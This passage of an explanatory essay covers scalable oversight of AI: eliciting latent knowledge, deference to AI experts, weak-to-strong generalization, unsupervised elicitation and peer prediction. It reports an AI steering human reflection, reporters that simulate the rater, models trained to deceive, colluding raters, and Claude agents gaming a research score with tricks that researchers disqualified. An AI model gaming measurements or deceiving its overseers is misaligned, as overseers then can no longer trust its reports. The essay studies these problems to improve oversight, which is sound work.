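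An AI could also interfere with people's reflection. For example, microscopic machines could nudge small events in people's brains so that, after years of thought, they come to favour whatever the AI favours. Each nudge would look like chance in their model of the world. They could still object without understanding the machines, because they already understand the idea of something steering their decisions. If the AI chose the nudges for their effect, it must have represented that effect, so an honest AI could report it. This helps only if people have already solved the problem of getting honest reports.

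### Interpretations that fit by accident

Even a reporter that does translate the predictor's internal states might translate them incorrectly. It is trained on the answers people gave, without labels showing which part of the predictor represents the diamond, so it can learn any interpretation of the predictor that makes those answers true.

Suppose people have labelled 20 videos "yes" or "no", and the predictor contains 50,000 units, which form about 1.25 billion pairs. If we treat each pair as giving a random yes or no for each video, the chance that a pair matches all 20 labels is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. So around 1,200 pairs would match by accident, and a reporter could treat any of them as meaning "the diamond is in the room".

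With 40 labels, the expected number of accidental matches falls to about 0.001, so more data works well against coincidences. It doesn't help against a reporter that predicts the labeller's answers and then picks an interpretation that makes them true, because such a reporter would match any number of labels. Logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work around 1930 that any consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language has an interpretation that makes them all true, so truth under *some* interpretation is very easy to achieve.

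Externalists can reply that they never thought true sentences were enough to fix a word's meaning. The samples behind the word and the way it reached its users also matter. Similarly, which part of a network represents diamonds should depend on what caused that part to respond as it does. Researchers could look for that cause in the network's training history as well as its final state.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to its vault example, takes a similar approach. It treats "the diamond remains in the vault" as whatever normally causes a diamond to appear on camera. If a diamond appears for some other reason, something may be wrong. This resembles Putnam's account of explaining "water" by pointing at a glass, and it has the same weakness. Somebody has to decide which differences count, since a new lamp in the vault would also change how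 the diamond comes to appear on camera.

### Could an AI be the expert?

An AI could take over the experts' part in Putnam's division of linguistic labour only if its words mean what ours do. A medical chatbot, for example, may seem unlikely to mean what we do by "headache", because it has never had one.

Burge's arguments suggest that an AI could share the concept anyway. People who have been blind from birth can talk about red, and the patient in Burge's example had the concept of arthritis even though he partly misunderstood it. A medical chatbot is built to diagnose patients, so some of its internal states have the function of carrying information about their headaches. It also changes how it uses a word when people correct it. If using a public word and accepting correction are enough for a person to have a concept, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be enough for the chatbot. The case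 is weaker for a program trained only to continue text, because its function concerns words rather than patients.

On this argument, the chatbot uses words with the meanings people give them, however much it knows about headaches. It could be the best judge of whether someone has a migraine even though people determine what "migraine" means. That is convenient for overseers, because the standard doesn't change. But people and the AI can't each defer to the other about what a word means. If people use "tree" for whatever the AI counts as a tree, and the AI uses it for whatever people call a tree, then neither has settled how many trees are in the aspen grove.

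Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that if an AI's outputs have meanings at all, it is a natural step to let artificial experts determine meanings too. This is most plausible when the AI discovered the category itself.

Cappelen and Dever describe such a case in another work. People in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why, so researchers give an AI medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic data. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. No human word covers all three. Their *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* calls meanings that humans lack *alien contents*.

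People could look for a close enough concept of their own or try to acquire the AI's. To acquire it, they might introduce the word "gloobish" for the new factor and define it as "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever think this is too easy. You could likewise stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of Homer's *Iliad* means in Greek, and you would be no closer to understanding Greek. People want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as "elm" meant elms when Putnam used it.

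Cappelen and Dever have two doubts about whether deferring to the AI would achieve this. First, deference may require respect for someone who knows more, and it may not be appropriate to respect an AI, or an AI may not have knowledge as we understand it. Second, even if people can acquire meanings by deferring to other people, they may not be able to acquire them by deferring to an AI. The first doubt seems less serious, since people who distrust all doctors can still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. The second is harder to answer because we don't know what gives an AI's internal categories their meaning.

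If "gloobish" does acquire the AI's meaning, a lay rater could set a standard by writing "reward reports that correctly identify gloobish patients". But no human expert could tell the rater whether a report met that standard. And if the AI's own verdicts defined the word, the AI could never be wrong about who was gloobish.

### Testimony or a reading on a dial

People could avoid most of these questions by treating an AI as an instrument. A thermometer doesn't understand temperature, and nobody needs to know what its mercury "means" to learn from it. Cappelen and Dever consider this view using a program that flashes a light when given a photograph of a stop sign. The flash may just be evidence of a stop sign, with no content of its own.

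They doubt that this avoids the difficulty, because we first have to know what the program detects. Its training shows only that it responds to some property that most stop signs in the training photographs had and most other objects lacked. A few bits of coloured tape on a sign can make such a program fail, though a person would hardly notice them. So the program may be tracking something other than whether an object is a stop sign, and we can't assume that it will keep matching stop signs in new photographs. A defender of the instrument view can reply that we could test the program on more photographs. That works for stop signs, because people can recognise them, but it doesn't help with gloobish patients.

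The case for treating an AI as a testifier, a speaker whose word we can take, is that it can say what it means by a term, answer objections and withdraw a claim, none of which a thermometer can do. A rater who asks it whether "gloobish" applies to a patient with a cold can learn something about the concept from the reply.

On the other side, a human witness takes responsibility for their word, and others can hold them to it. It is unclear what that would mean for an AI. The vault example suggests a more practical objection. A direct translator that says the diamond is in the room passes on what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, while a human simulator that says the same thing passes on a prediction about its audience. Taking the simulator's word would be a mistake even if the predictor knew everything about the vault. A listener therefore has reason to treat an AI as a witness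 only if they have reason to think it is translating, and its agreement with human labels doesn't give them one.

An AI might also judge badly when its own work is involved. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and people at Epoch know what they want from a chart or a research plan.

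Suppose one of the models preferred its own charts to better ones that people had made. If the model's verdicts defined good work, this preference would be correct. Epoch could call it a bias only because Epoch has its own standard and people who can apply it. A model that judged its own research in a field no human understood might have the same bias, and nobody could detect it. Hiding who produced each piece of work is an easy precaution, but it wouldn't help if the model favors its own writing style.

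## Evidence of correctness without a competent judge

Even when nobody can judge a whole answer the way Epoch's staff can judge a chart, there may be some evidence about whether it is correct. A specialist may know that part of the answer is wrong, the answer may contradict another one, or somebody may act on it and see what happens.

### Specialists who can only say no

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from expert judgments that only rule out a possible answer. For example, if a patient's illness could be a disease of the heart, lungs, nerves or kidneys, no available doctor may know all four fields well enough to diagnose it, but a cardiologist may still be sure that it isn't the heart.

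For each question, the developer picks one of the $K$ possible answers at random and asks a specialist in the question's field whether it is right. If the specialist says yes, the developer knows the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the developer checks whether the AI chose that rejected answer.

A right answer never matches the ruled-out option. A wrong answer matches it one time in $K-1$, because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If $A$ is the AI's accuracy and $q$ is how often it avoids the ruled-out option, then

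$$1 - q = \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad A = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

Suppose specialists rule out one wrong option on each of 1,000 four-option questions, without needing to know the right answer to any of them, and the AI chooses the ruled-out option 100 times. Only a third of its errors should be ruled-out options, so it probably made about 300 errors, and its accuracy is about 70%.

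The estimate is noisy because most errors stay hidden. At 70% accuracy with four options, a developer needs almost four times as many rejections as known answers to get the same precision. On medical exam questions, estimates from 300 rejections averaged 92.7%, the same as the score from the full answer key. On a harder general test, they also averaged within a point of the answer-key score, but individual estimates varied by about 12 points. When Yin and colleagues combined rejections with some known answers, the estimates came within a point of the answer-key score on four of five tests but were almost six points too high on GPQA. The team also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI systems, and the systems it found beat handmade designs.

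No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the rejections from answer keys, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If specialists wrongly rejected their own option 10% of the time when it was right, the estimate in the example would fall from 70% to about 64%. If the AI shares a specialist's mistake, the estimate is too high instead, because the AI gets credit for avoiding an option that was right.

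The method also can't detect when the right answer is missing from the list. If the patients all have a fifth disease, every specialist will correctly say no. An AI that always picks one of the four options will always be wrong, but it will match the ruled-out option only a quarter of the time, so the formula will give it an accuracy of 25%.

### Answers that contradict each other

A rater can notice that two answers conflict without knowing which is wrong. Suppose a parent asks an AI how much of a medicine to give a 20-kilogram child, and later asks the same about a 44-pound child. These are the same weight, so a rater who knows no pharmacology can require the two doses to match.

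Contradictions give a minimum for a system's error rate. When two answers to the same question conflict, at least one is wrong, so if 18% of pairs conflict, at least 9% of the answers are wrong. A system that answers yes-or-no questions and makes independent errors 10% of the time would contradict itself at about this rate. But a system that makes the same mistake both times never contradicts itself. For example, an AI that calculates a child's dose using the adult dose per kilogram could give the same dangerous answer whether the weight is entered as 20 kilograms or 44 pounds.

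People's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers never conflicted, but only 60% were right on the test questions, where chance would give 50%.

Asking an AI more questions won't expose a mistake if its answers are all consistent with each other. Suppose an AI uses "compact" to mean "bounded". It will say that (0,1) is compact, that the whole number line isn't, and that any part of a compact set is compact. These answers can't contradict each other, because they are all true of bounded sets. To catch the error, the rater needs a fact from another source, such as the mathematical rule that an interval missing an endpoint is never compact.

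Consistency can still improve a model's training data. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took maths problems where a model had accepted several solutions with different answers, and kept only the solution in which it was most confident. Training on the corrected labels worked nearly as well as training on a small set of true labels, both for school mathematics and for choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The conflicting answers showed only that some labels were wrong, so the improvement must have come from the model's confidence being a fairly good guide to which ones.

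### A strong student with a weak teacher

Even when a developer has only a rater's labels, a capable model trained on them may become more accurate than the rater. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included.

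They measured success by the share of the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions. It recovered much less of it when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to RLHF. To explain the gains, Burns and colleagues suggested that a large model already has good concepts of the things the teacher is trying to label, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use.

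They also warned that their experiment might be easier than supervising a superhuman model. A large model may not readily predict a small model's odd mistakes. But future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, so a student could more easily learn to predict what the rater would say, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

A student that copies its teacher exactly gains nothing. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes this idea precise: the 2024 paper finds that the gain is roughly equal to the *misfit*, or how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the relation as

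$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is small only under suitable conditions. Yes-or-no questions show why the conditions matter. Suppose a teacher is wrong 30% of the time and the student disagrees with it on 12% of questions. If the student is right every time they disagree, its error rate is 18%. If the student is right on only 3% and wrong on 9%, its error rate rises to 36%. A developer who doesn't know the answers sees the same 12% disagreement in both cases.

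According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. Suppose one rater answers 20% of questions wrong at random, while another answers only 10% wrong, but always by taking a technical term in its everyday sense. With enough examples, a student may learn to ignore the first rater's errors because it can't predict them, but a capable student can learn the rule behind the second rater's errors.

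The gains may also occur because researchers stop training before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists this among several explanations. If it is right, more training on the same labels could make a student worse.

Researchers have tried to limit the damage from bad labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a student learns from several teachers and adjusts how much weight to give each. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one that was. This wouldn't help if all the teachers shared a misconception. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data with systematic biases, for example towards some demographic groups, and proposes retraining the student on the cases where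 it is most confident. However, *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning when to trust the teacher, cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can make a student's training fail entirely when the new questions differ from those the teacher learned on.

The largest reported gain came from AI systems that designed the training methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat-preference task, where the best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. When the team tried one of the leading methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within the range of chance. They suspected the cause was their simple way of reading the model's preferences.

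The agents could also submit unlimited predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR. The student never trained on those answers, but the search for a method depended on them. A developer in a field where nobody knows the answers couldn't run the same search, and would have to hope that a method found elsewhere still worked.

### Labels that fit together

In *unsupervised elicitation*, the model produces the labels without a teacher. The developer supplies questions and perhaps a short description of the task. Wen and colleagues introduced a version in 2025 called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in which an algorithm searches for the labels that fit together best according to the model.

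They illustrate it with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same pair of claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labelling honesty and correct code "more harmless" is a coherent choice, because a model that sees one of these labels can easily guess the other. Labelling lying and correct code "more harmless" is harder to make sense of. The algorithm gives a set of labels, $D$, the score

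$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

Here $P(D)$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Without the contradiction term, labelling every claim "true" would score well, because identical labels are easy to predict. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or changes one at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if the score goes up.

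| Task | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78% | 77% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92% | 91% |
| Guessing which author is male | 81% | 80% |

On the last task, this was about 20 points better than the human guessers. The researchers also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built this way. On average it scored about as well as a chatbot whose reward model had learned from the company's human ratings, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another AI reward model, so they show that it rated the two chatbots about equally on average, which doesn't establish that they were equally good.

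ICM works only if the model already has the right concept. The researchers invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to pick the better of two poems. ICM did no better than guessing, which is unsurprising because nothing in the poems or the instructions revealed what the person liked.

Shrivastava and colleagues later found that much simpler methods, such as repeatedly feeding a model's own answers back to it as examples, did nearly as well on the same tasks. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished. Developers would need to know the answers to stop at the peak, and the method is meant for developers who don't know them. On the misconceptions task, the consistency rule may also have leaked information from the answer key. It required the model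 to give several answers the same label whenever the answer key did, even if they were all false, so recognising one obvious falsehood could reveal that the others were false too.

The bigger problem is that labels can be consistent with each other for the wrong reason. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of right and wrong solutions to school maths problems, adding a character who agreed with one solution in each pair at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation made much less difference, and changing the tense made almost none, presumably because agreement is more salient to models than grammar.

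In another test, the researchers asked models to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the researchers asked for political leaning instead, the methods worked. The methods seemed to find whichever concept was most prominent in the model, regardless of the prompt. The researchers tested simpler methods related to ICM, not ICM itself, but ICM also rewards any concept that makes labels easy to predict.

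The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics, even though the opinions had no correct label. Canavan and colleagues admit that mixing the two was unrealistic. In a more practical test, models had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after seeing training data that was at least 99% safe. Each score was the probability of ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method that relied on this data scored above 0.75. A method trained only on labelled comparisons of which number is larger scored 0.87 with a large model, but 0.67 with a smaller one. Any lay rater could supply labels like those, so labelling easy questions may sometimes be better than labelling none.

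*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this theoretically, showing that methods like these succeed when the model's initial expectations are close to the process that generated the data. So they can bring out something a model mostly has right. If the model's most prominent concept is a popular human misconception, they will probably bring that out instead, and without an answer key the developer may not notice until something goes badly wrong.

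### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

*Peer prediction* comes from research on how to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. It rewards people according to how well their reports help predict other people's reports.

Suppose Maya and Tom each examine an AI's answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Their private judgments are independent, and each is correct 80% of the time. A third party, the predictor, knows this and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Tom will say "wrong". If Maya says "wrong", the predictor raises this to 68%, because Tom will agree if both are correct (0.8 × 0.8) or both are mistaken (0.2 × 0.2). Maya's score is

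$$\log P(\text{Tom's report} \mid \text{Maya's report}) - \log P(\text{Tom's report})$$

If Maya reports honestly, she can expect to score about 0.07, using natural logarithms. If she reports the opposite of what she thinks, she will usually mislead the predictor about Tom and can expect about −0.21. If she says "wrong" every time without reading the answer, she can expect about −0.07. So Maya does best by reading the answer and reporting what she thinks, even though nobody finds out whether the answer was right.

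Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply this to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They use a known theorem that honesty is an equilibrium if the participants and the predictor all start with the same beliefs about how the reports are related. This means that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. They also prove an approximate version for large, varied groups whose beliefs differ.

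To test peer prediction, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then retrained the model to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a predictor about one-sixtieth its size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Having an AI judge rate the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge was about 50 times larger than the predictor. The predictor can be weak because it only has to estimate how much one answer helps predict another, not decide which is correct.

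Four copies of one model supplied the answers, and only one had instructions to deceive. This setting is favourable to the method because a deceptive copy stands out among honest ones. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, and peer prediction had little effect on models that had not been trained to deceive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can undo deliberate deception than that it can correct errors all the copies share.

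Shared errors can even raise scores. If Maya and Tom have the same misconception and always agree, and the predictor knows that they do, Maya's report raises the predictor's probability for Tom's report from 50% to 100%. She scores 0.69, about ten times her score for an honest, independent judgment, whether or not they are right. As with any group of experts, their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when their judgments are less independent.

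A mathematician among raters who think "compact" means small could lose points by correctly answering "no", because the predictor would then expect the others to say "no" too. She might do better by explaining that people often confuse the word with its everyday meaning, which would help the predictor predict their mistake. Qiu and colleagues rely on this kind of advantage when they argue that informed participants can help predict less informed ones. The explanation helps only if the predictor understands it well enough to use it.

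Participants could also collude, for instance by saying "right" whenever a question has an even number of words. A predictor who had learned that their reports are correlated would reward them for it. The main theorem covers only a participant who lies alone, and the researchers describe collusion as a problem that needs more work.

### Waiting to see what happens

A person who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge its results, such as whether a repaired air conditioner blows cold air. A lay rater can therefore set "the car starts" as the standard for a repair, leave the method to an AI, and check whether the repair meets that standard.

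A good result is weaker evidence for advice when it would often have happened anyway. Suppose 80% of patients with some illness recover without treatment, and 85% recover if they follow an AI's advice. One recovery is almost no evidence that the advice works, since recovery is only about 1.06 times as likely if it does. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to randomly assign about 900 patients to each group. A rater can ask for such a trial without knowing any medicine, but watching a few patients recover can't replace it.

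Rare failures are also easy to miss. A program that crashes once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without crashing. Waiting for users to report the crash may be acceptable if it only loses a document, but it is too late if the program controls a reactor.

Some harms take years to appear, and a developer training a model cannot wait that long for a label. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in those women's daughters. A rater in 1950 who judged the treatment by whether babies were born healthy would have had no reason to suspect the cancer risk.

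An AI that works towards a measured result may also find a way to produce the measurement without the result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes two examples from the company's experiment with nine copies of Claude. One copy noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another, on a coding task, ran the programs to see whether they worked. Running programs is a sensible way to find working ones, but the experiment was meant to find out how much a student could learn from a weak teacher.

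The researchers disqualified these entries and said they hadn't predicted such tricks. They could recognise the tricks because they knew what the score was supposed to measure and could follow what the agents had done. A lay overseer who saw only the score would have rewarded these entries.

Testing a method on tasks it wasn't designed for is a useful precaution that doesn't require the overseer to understand the method. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding when Anthropic moved it from chat to these new tasks. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at coding. But to calculate the coding scores, someone still had to know which programs were correct.
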